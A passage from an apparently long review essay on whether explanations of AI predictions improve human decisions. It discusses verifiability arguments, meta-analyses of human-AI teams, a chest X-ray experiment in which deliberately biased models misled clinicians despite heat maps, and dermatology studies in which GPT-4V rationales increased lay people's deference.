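This is less than s whenever v is less than A·s. If solving takes ten minutes, checking takes one, and the system is right only 60% of the time, she needs five minutes per problem on average and is as accurate as if she had solved them all. A mediocre system is therefore useful when its answers are easy to check. The calculation assumes that every correct answer comes with something to check, which is not quite true even of mazes, because the system has no path to highlight when none exists.

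A list of influential features offers no such check because, as Hatherley and colleagues also argue, it does not show whether the output is justified. At best, the list contains something so odd that the user rejects the output. In the pricing experiments, the weight on bathrooms could have prompted participants to reject the inflated prices, but those who could see the weights rejected these prices less often than those who could not. Fok and Weld conclude that whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning faithfully hardly matters for decisions about individual cases, though they accept that a faithful explanation may help a developer find faults.

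Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let users verify the answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, where they judged that it did not, the combination did better than either alone only three times. In those three, it also did so when users saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known. The five successes also come from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, where the answer already exists and someone can look it up or trace it. None of them involves predicting a person's future. The argument fits the hypothesis that explanations help least in early intervention, but these results do not test that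 hypothesis.

It is also a demanding standard to require that a person working with a system do better than either one alone. A hospital may have good reasons to keep a physician in charge, and an explanation that improved her decisions would then be useful even if the model did better alone.

Persuasive explanations seem to be a poor substitute for explanations that people can check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only an AI system's predictions were more accurate than the system. The share was similar among participants who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read either of two persuasive versions. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

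### How much an explanation could add

A disappointing experiment can mean that people used a good explanation badly, or that no explanation could have helped them much. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to tell these apart. They begin with an ideal user who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. Let R(V) be her expected score when she has information V. Since a program computes the explanation from the case's features and the model's prediction,

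R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction).

The explanation adds nothing for her. If she can see every feature the model uses, the prediction adds nothing either. An explanation can therefore help real people only because they don't extract all the information in the features.

Guo and colleagues derive three quantities from this. The first is the most that anyone could gain from examining the case, R(features) − R(nothing), where R(nothing) is the score of an ideal user who knows only how common each outcome is. The second is the part of that gain that people's unaided decisions do not already capture. They measure this by giving the ideal user those decisions instead of the features and seeing how far her score falls below R(features). The third is what people actually gain when shown the explanation.

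Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake. An ideal user who knows only this would classify 50% of them correctly. If she could reach 85% by reading the reviews, they could add at most 35 percentage points. If she could reach 60% using only the decisions people made without help, an explanation could add at most the remaining 25 points. An explanation that raises people's accuracy by 10 points has achieved a good part of what was possible. These numbers are invented, but one of two experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed was about fake hotel reviews.

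*Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts people's unaided accuracy in that experiment, by Lai and Tan, at 51.1%, barely above chance. Guo and colleagues estimate that highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). They estimate a gain of 8 points from showing two similar reviews, one that the model classified as genuine and one that it classified as fake, and a gain of 7 points (3 to 10) from highlighting random words.

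Highlighting random words also helped, which suggests that most of the benefit did not come from the information in the highlights. Highlights of any kind may have made people more willing to follow a system that was better at the task than they were, or made them read more carefully. Guo and colleagues attribute the overall gains to people's limited ability to judge unaided, which fits either explanation. Neither explanation would mean that people had become better at spotting the system's errors.

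In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The researchers tested explanations written by experts and three kinds generated from the model. One kind highlighted words supporting the model's preferred answer, another highlighted words supporting both answers, and the third switched between the two depending on the case. The effects on accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 percentage point for books and from 0 to −2 for beers. The worst result, for highlights supporting both answers on beer reviews, was reliably below zero. According to the reanalysis, the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot study of people working without explanations would have predicted the failure.

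They also reject the claim that an explanation must let users verify the model's answer. A statement of a model's overall accuracy doesn't verify any particular answer, but if the model is weak, it can lead users to rely on their own knowledge instead. This is a fair objection to a strict reading of Fok and Weld, though such a statement is closer to a confidence score than to an explanation. The gains in the hotel experiment do not refute Fok and Weld either, because people can improve by following a better system without outperforming it. On both accounts, an explanation is of little use if it gives users nothing that helps them judge the case, and both suggest testing for this before building one.

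### Pooled results

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, are a better guide to the typical effect. They usually express that effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examined explanations specifically, using 33 studies from 27 articles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and, according to Haag, found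 a positive effect overall.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People with explained AI against people alone | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with explained AI against people with unexplained AI | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

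People with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, as in the pricing experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with a study in which one AI system scored 73% on fake hotel reviews and another scored 73% on pictures of birds. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. They suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

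The kind of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost performance on decisions (g = −0.27) and did better on tasks such as writing, though the gain there was not itself significant. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, nor did showing its confidence or recruiting experts instead of lay people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to these factors. Their evidence does not fully support this advice, because they compared experiments that included explanations with different experiments that did not, and the tasks and systems also varied. They also had too few studies to test whether explanations help only for certain pairings of task and system.

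Haag's last comparison avoids this problem because the people with and without explanations took part in the same experiments. It covers 7,706 participants and finds a very small benefit. The benefit was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 where the risk was high, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.05, not significantly different from zero, where the risk was low. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and its interval included zero. When Haag instead removed five unusual results, the effect was 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared, so the small average probably isn't the result of many large gains and losses cancelling out.

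A hospital choosing between a robust tool and an explained one needs to know how much lost accuracy such an effect could offset. In the invented example of the emergency physician, the explained tool was six points less accurate and had to improve her decisions by nearly four points to match the robust one. If physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points. Even with a standard deviation of 20 points and an effect at the top of Haag's interval, the gain would be 3.2 points. An average explanation could therefore make up for a small difference in accuracy, but not for one as large as in the example.

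Some explanations might help more than the average one, but Haag's analysis does little to identify them. Haag found no significant difference in effect between lists of influential features, similar examples, and counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different output. These categories do not separate explanations that users can check from those they cannot, so the comparison does not test Fok and Weld's argument.

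There is also little evidence for so large a field. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a study with users. They did not count conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish such studies more often.

Combining independent judgements from people and AI can also improve joint decisions. *Beyond AI advice* compares this method with explained AI advice and finds it more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse on the fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgements were close to guesses and added little.

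## Diagnosing respiratory failure with a biased model

More than three million hospital patients in the United States develop acute respiratory failure each year, which means they need substantial help to breathe. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways. A patient can have any combination of them. Pneumonia needs antibiotics, heart failure needs diuretics and COPD needs steroids.

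*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a heat map showing which parts of an X-ray a model used would help clinicians notice when it was diagnosing these conditions from irrelevant parts. The researchers varied whether the model was sound and whether clinicians saw an explanation.

### Shortcuts in medical images

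Medical images contain many shortcuts that models can learn. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks beside skin lesions, the position of patients in X-rays for COVID-19, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can do well on old images by recognizing the drain. When the researchers excluded images with drains from two large X-ray collections, performance fell. Hospitals most need the diagnosis for patients without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet.

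Explanations have helped researchers find such faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look at its workings revealed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. The paper also reports that DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and other post hoc methods to examine models that detected COVID-19 from scans. As in the pneumonia project, these were researchers studying a model at length, not clinicians treating a patient.

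In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, the Michigan team (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021) had trained its own model on 1,618 patients with respiratory failure and tested it at a hospital in another region. Measured against diagnosis codes and medication records, the model's AUC stayed at 0.82 for heart failure and rose from 0.76 to 0.86 for COPD, but fell from 0.71 to 0.65 for pneumonia. Heat maps showed that the model used pacemakers as a shortcut for identifying heart failure, so it might miss the condition in patients without one. The researchers suggested that clinicians might be able to recognize a shortcut and discount the output. The US Food and Drug Administration has similarly asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review.

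### The experiment

According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states completed an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each judged nine vignettes, which gave a patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged two without help, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. For every vignette, they assessed all three possible causes of respiratory failure.

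The model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores and 226 to see heat maps as well, which appeared whenever a score was above 50. For three of the six vignettes, the predictions came from a standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate. For the other three, one of the scores came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, of which each clinician met one:

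- a high score for pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over;
- a high score for heart failure in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more;
- a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

The clinicians did not know which kind of prediction they were seeing. The standard model's heat map for pneumonia highlighted clinically relevant areas of the lung. The heat map from the age-biased model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, because the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the biased model's predictions.

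AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the following accuracies for the three diagnoses:

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model, scores and heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model, scores and heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

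The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11.3 lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from a drop in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits the study's design, in which the biased scores always indicated disease.

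Heat maps also added 1.5 points to accuracy with the standard model. Each group made roughly 2,000 assessments with that model, so the margin of error would be about 2.6 points either way even if all the assessments were independent, and the gain could easily be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant either.

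### A sound model without reasons or a biased one with them

The comparison closest to a hospital's choice is between the second and fifth rows of the table. Clinicians were right in 75.9% of assessments with the sound, unexplained model and in 63.9% with the biased, explained one, a difference of 12 points. Replacing the sound model with the biased one lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, and adding heat maps to the biased model recovered only 2.2 of them. Heat maps therefore do little to make up for a model that is badly wrong about the patients in question.

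A real model with a shortcut would not be wrong about everyone. Suppose an explained model works as well as the standard one for most assessments, but a bias like those in the experiment affects a share w of them. If the accuracies in the table carried over, clinicians using it would be right in

77.4 − 13.5w

per cent of assessments. This equals the 75.9% for the sound, unexplained model when w is 0.11. If the bias affected 5% of assessments, the explained model would come out slightly ahead, at 76.7%. At 25% it would be almost two points behind, at 74.0%. The explained model's advantage at low values of w also depends entirely on the 1.5-point gain, which may not be real. Without it, any bias at all would make the explained model the worse choice. And the average would hide the fact that the errors fall on one group of patients, such as those over 80.

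The researchers built an extreme bias into the model. A model that gives every patient over 80 a high score for pneumonia cannot distinguish among them, whereas an ordinary shortcut shifts only some predictions. The 12-point difference therefore probably overstates what a hospital would lose by choosing a typical fragile model. But the extreme bias also made the fault easier to see. In the 2021 paper, Jabbour and colleagues found that their model's heat maps highlighted appropriate parts of the X-ray even when its diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians who overlook a heat map that highlights the spine are unlikely to gain much from one that highlights the lungs when the diagnosis is wrong.

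Later work by the same team suggests that clinicians also follow less contrived errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used mistakes that a model trained to diagnose respiratory failure had made on real cases. On those cases, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time before seeing any predictions and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong ones. This 12-point drop is close to the 11.3-point drop in the earlier experiment, although that experiment measured diagnosis rather than treatment.

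The experiment also did not include an inherently interpretable model, such as a points score. A score that listed "aged 80 or over" as its largest item would have shown the bias much more directly than highlighted bones did. Clinicians might still have accepted the score, since old age is a believable reason to suspect pneumonia.

### Why the heat maps did not help

Clinicians could check the heat maps against the patient's X-ray and test results, so the finding is evidence against the hypothesis that explanations help most in diagnosis.

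One possible reason is that few of the clinicians knew what to look for. Two thirds were unaware that a model could be systematically biased against some patients, and fewer than a third had used a decision support tool. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. In this case, they would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realize that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was overestimating pneumonia in old people. At any step, they might reasonably have assumed the model had detected something they could not see.

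That assumption is sometimes correct. The 2021 model often diagnosed COPD using the area around the windpipe, which clinical references do not emphasize. Jabbour and colleagues pointed out that a narrowed windpipe can be a sign of severe airflow obstruction, and that training clinicians to look for it might be useful. A clinician who dismissed every unfamiliar heat map would have dismissed this one too. Highlighted regions show where a model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Diagnosing respiratory failure also depends on symptoms and laboratory results as well as the X-ray.

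Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the result, because the participants were answering an online survey, not treating patients in an emergency. It would matter more on a ward. In an editorial published with the study, *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) called the results concerning and warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse. They added that the same deference may benefit patients where the model performs well. This supports the robust model, since clinicians who will follow either tool do better with the one that is right more often.

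Clinical experience only partly protects against following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers some reason to trust the rest.

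### Would a better explanation have worked?

One kind of heat map failed, but other explanations might still work. The researchers thought that images might be a poor way to convey what a model is doing and that text might work better, according to Healthcare Dive. They also suggested that clinicians might need more training and experience with explanations. Written rationales have since become much easier to produce, but a fluent one can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

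Telling people what to look for could matter more than the format of the explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that such explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible shortcut if the user already knows about that shortcut. When the shortcut was unknown, the methods it tested could not reliably detect it. In the flat-pricing experiments, a message about the odd layout similarly led people to correct the model more. But a hospital that knows its model mistakes old age for pneumonia can have the model repaired or stop using it for old patients, and clinicians would then no longer need the heat map to find the fault.

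*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post hoc explanations may expose shortcuts nobody has anticipated, and proposes a way to score explanation techniques on this ability. But a technique could score well because its output contains traces of the shortcut, and a busy clinician could still overlook them.

More elaborate explanations can also make decisions worse. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians diagnosed breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it. But with two of the later versions, which added explanations, they were about seven percentage points less accurate than with the first version.

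### Withholding doubtful predictions

A hospital could also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, instead of relying on clinicians to reject them. The 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues tested this approach, called selective prediction, with 259 clinicians in nine states. Each treated three patients without a model and then six with one. For three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one of the three conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. In place of wrong predictions, the other 134 saw a message that the model deferred to them. They had to confirm beforehand that this message expressed no opinion about the patient.

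The results below cover only the predictions the system would withhold. A false positive here is an unnecessary treatment, and a false negative is a missed treatment. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% (47–75) | 40% (18–67) | 31% (22–42) |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% (36–65) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (31–53) |
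| Prediction withheld | 55% (40–69) | 41% (19–68) | 42% (31–53) |

Withholding wrong predictions returned unnecessary treatments to about their original rate, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they had without a model. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, despite confirming that it was not. Clinicians may also have given more weight to causes whose scores they could still see. Missed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment in respiratory failure, so the partial recovery in accuracy could overstate the benefit to patients.

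These results came from an almost ideal version of the system. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. A real hospital would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would miss some.

The 78 clinicians who had used decision support tools before lost 9 points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions and regained all 9 when the system withheld those predictions. The 181 without such experience lost 12 points and regained only 3. This suggests that training might help, but the analysis was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

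## Diagnosing skin disease with four kinds of explanation

After their heat maps failed to help clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues thought text might explain a model better than images do. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heat maps, similar images and written rationales with bare predictions, in one experiment with lay people and another with primary care physicians. The written rationale seemed to help lay people most and physicians least. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in August 2026. The detailed figures below come from the preprint, which has the same sample sizes and main conclusions as the published abstract in Stanford University's *All Publications*.

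### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or an ordinary mole. They had read a short tutorial on warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders. Each person judged 12 images, drawn from a pool split evenly between melanomas and moles and between light and dark skin. The researchers sampled the images so that the model classified ten of the 12 correctly, an accuracy of 83.3%.

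In the second, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. Ten images showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a lymphoma of the skin, and two showed other conditions. The model was right about 79.2% of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the model's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation;
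- a heat map of the photograph;
- three similar images with the diagnosis that the model had predicted;
- a written rationale from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images.

Image-based explanations are the usual kind in this field. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found them in 17 of 26 papers on skin cancer tools that explain their output.

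Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the model's advice. Some diagnosed each image on their own, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and the researchers gave GPT-4V the image and the classifier's label and asked for reasons. The prompt told it to list only reasons, so it had no opportunity to disagree with the label. It also had no information about how the classifier worked. Its rationale was therefore an argument for the label, and would have been the same however the classifier had reached it. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V gave as a reason that one half of the mole's shape did not match the other.

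### Lay people followed the rationale, right or wrong

Lay people were right on 69.7% of images on their own and 75.8% with the model's advice. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the model accuracy below which the advice would lower their accuracy overall. It was calculated from the first two columns and is not in the preprint.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | Overall | Harmful below |
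|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The rationale produced the largest gain and the largest loss. Neither differed significantly from the result with the prediction alone when tested separately (p = 0.183 for the gain and p = 0.108 for the loss), but the gap between gain and loss was significantly wider with the rationale (p = 0.032). This fits Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the rationale made people defer to the model more, whether or not it was right.

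The last column supports the same conclusion. The model accuracy below which advice became harmful is almost the same for all four displays. If an explanation had helped people tell good advice from bad, its threshold would have been noticeably lower.

Xu and colleagues suggest that users accept a fluent rationale more easily than a heat map, which they have to interpret, or a set of similar images, which they have to compare with their own. A phrase such as "irregular border" may also change what they see in an ambiguous image. When the model was wrong, the rationale weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

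Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the model was right, rationales they rated poor still improved lay people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office, that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This claim is stronger than the comparison supports, because people could do better with poor rationales than with other poor explanations without preferring vague rationales to specific ones.

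### How much accuracy the rationale could offset

The lay results make it possible to estimate how much less accurate an explained model could be and still lead to equally good decisions. The calculation is not in the preprint. Let A be the model's accuracy, and suppose that people react to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment. The advice then changes their accuracy, in percentage points, by

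13.4·A − 21.1·(1 − A) with the written rationale,

8.6·A − 14.6·(1 − A) with prediction only.

An unexplained model with 83.3% accuracy adds 4.7 points, and a model with a written rationale adds the same amount at 74.9% accuracy. A developer could therefore give up about eight points of accuracy for the rationale without making lay people's decisions worse. In the earlier emergency physician example, the two tools were six points apart, so an explanation with this effect would have been enough to close the gap.

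If both models are equally accurate, the rationale's advantage over the bare prediction shrinks as accuracy falls and disappears at 57.5%. At that accuracy, people would do better with no model, since the rationale does net harm below about 61% and the bare prediction below about 63%.

The eight-point estimate is fragile. The rationale's overall advantage over showing only the prediction was 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.102), so the true figure could be zero. The estimate of the losses is also based on only two images per participant. People might follow either model less if they noticed it making more mistakes.

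The calculation also assumes that the weaker model's extra errors would mislead people as often as the errors in the experiment did. Xu and colleagues found that the classifier tended to make errors on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features, and that people did better than it did on some of them. A model that fails because a clinic uses a different camera might make mistakes that people are worse at catching.

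Some errors also do more harm than others. The model's advice raised accuracy on moles by 11.1 points but on melanomas by only 0.5, which was not significant, so most of the benefit was fewer false alarms. If a less accurate model missed more melanomas, and people accepted those misses because of the rationale, the harm could easily outweigh a gain of the same size on moles.

The rationale helped by making people copy the model more often. As with the emergency physician, telling people to follow the more accurate, unexplained model could improve their accuracy more. Someone who always copied that model would be right 83.3% of the time, compared with about 74% for people who used the explained model, which was right 74.9% of the time, and its rationale.

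### Physicians gained least from the rationale

The physicians had a much harder task. Without the model, their first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of images, and one of their three diagnoses was right for 16.1%. The model's advice raised these figures by the following numbers of points:

| Display | First diagnosis | Any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
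| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

On the first diagnosis, physicians gained most from the prediction alone and 8.1 points less from the written rationale (95% confidence interval, 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more). The difference was not statistically significant. The preprint's main text gives a p-value of 0.268, and a supplementary table gives 0.205, which fits the interval better. The study had eight combinations of display and order, averaging only 19 physicians each, so it could have missed a large difference.

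Zewe's statement that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" is true, on average, of the first diagnosis in this sample. When all three diagnoses are counted, clinicians did best with the heat map. The statement also does not establish that explanations hurt physicians, and a radiology experiment with a language model's reasoning, discussed in the next section, suggests that explanations can help.

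If the difference is real, it came from cases where the model was right. In those cases, the rationale improved accuracy by 10 points less than the prediction alone did (p = 0.105). Physicians may have under-relied on the model, rejecting correct advice because they found the stated reasons unconvincing.

When the model was wrong, its advice changed physicians' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points with any display. Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to physicians' training, but physicians who diagnose only 11.5% of cases correctly have few correct answers that wrong advice could change. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a rash, replacing her answer with the model's wrong one doesn't lower her accuracy. Accuracy therefore can't show how often physicians followed wrong advice. In the respiratory failure experiment, where clinicians were right 73% of the time without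 a model, biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11 points.

The rationale did seem to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the rationale and 0.08 without any AI, a significant difference (p = 0.018). When the model was wrong, every display except the rationale weakened this correlation. Xu and colleagues think physicians were cautious about the rationale and so considered each case more carefully. A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so the rationale could improve care even if her own diagnoses are no better. But the experiment did not follow patients, so it cannot show whether any would have received better treatment.

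### Expertise or the kind of decision

The hypothesis about diagnosis, treatment and early intervention is that an explanation's value depends on the kind of decision. Both of these experiments were about diagnosis, yet the rationale ranked first among lay people and last among physicians. If expertise caused that reversal, the user's training could matter as much as the kind of decision. Comparing physicians making diagnoses with counsellors choosing whom to help, for example, would then not separate the effect of training from the effect of the kind of decision.

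The reversal is weak evidence for this because the two groups did different tasks. Lay people chose between two answers after a tutorial, while physicians had to name a disease. Lay people were right about 70% of the time without help, so many more of their answers could change from right to wrong.

Xu and colleagues recruited the medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. They called a participant deferential if she gave correct answers only when the model was right. Adjusted for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

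But on such a hard task, this measure partly reflects ability. Suppose a physician ignores the model and diagnoses 11.5% of cases correctly. The model is wrong about two or three of her 12 cases, and she has a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of those wrong too. She would probably count as deferential even though she never followed the model. More knowledgeable participants would score as less deferential even if they accepted wrong advice just as often.

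*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, says that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the preprint's estimates do not show a steady trend. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the share who were deferential was 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years, but only 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20, and the second difference was not significant.

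Earlier work does not settle the question either. Xu and colleagues cite *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Tschandl and colleagues, as evidence that medical experience makes little difference to diagnosis with AI, and later as evidence that experts make better use of AI than non-experts do. Both claims can be true only if "better use" means something other than better diagnoses.

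Studies of dermatologists suggest that specialists can benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that explains its diagnoses of melanomas and moles in dermatological terms. Its explanations closely matched dermatologists' own. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses with this system than with a conventional AI system, and they trusted it more. Greater trust is useful only if the system is reliable. Xu and colleagues cite this study as one that found no significant difference in accuracy.

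A later study did find a benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists used AI predictions with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly) was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. The same people used both versions, so practice may account for some of the gain.

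These results are consistent with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help people who can check them. A dermatologist who reads that a lesion has a certain pattern of pigment can look for the pattern and judge what it means. A lay person can look for an irregular border but may not know how irregular an ordinary mole can be. The primary care physicians seldom recognised the diseases in the photographs, so their ability to check explanations may have been closer to that of lay people than their training suggests. This is a conjecture, because no experiment here gave all three groups the same images and explanations.

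### Seeing the advice first

In the flat-pricing experiments, participants who could see the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes if they had priced the flat themselves first. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order also matters when people diagnose skin disease.

Showing the advice first made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people (p = 0.650) or physicians (p = 0.572). The share of lay people who were deferential was about eight percentage points higher when the advice came first, but the difference was not significant for any of the four displays. Among physicians, the largest increase in that share was 19 points, which occurred with the written rationale. After adjustment for other characteristics, the increase was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.150).

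The preprint nevertheless calls this "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and its abstract says that early advice led to worse outcomes when the model was wrong. The abstract in *Nature Medicine* says only that showing the model's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia DBMI makes the stronger claim that clinicians who saw the advice first were noticeably more likely to defer to it.

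The comparison was also uneven, because people who diagnosed first could still see the advice when they gave their final answer, while the others answered after it had disappeared. Diagnosing first is probably a sensible precaution when a clinic has time for it, but it takes longer, and these experiments do not show that it leads to better diagnoses.

### Accuracy in the experiment and in a clinic

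The physicians saw a much more accurate model than the one the researchers had built. On the researchers' test images, the classifier's average accuracy across the four main diseases was 47.8%. A second classifier averaged 14.1% on the 30 other conditions it could name. To study how people react to an accurate model, the researchers then selected images on which the system was right about 79% of the time. That is reasonable, but physicians using this model in practice would receive far more wrong advice. If wrong advice really does them little harm, their gain would shrink roughly in proportion to the model's accuracy.

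An earlier experiment suggests that the consequences could be worse for some patients. According to Xu and colleagues, Groh and colleagues gave primary care physicians one of two tools for diagnosing skin disease, one 84% accurate and the other 47% accurate. Physicians are less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and the better tool narrowed that gap while the worse one widened it. The comparison shows directly how a model's accuracy affects physicians' decisions, which an experiment that only adds explanations to a single model cannot do.

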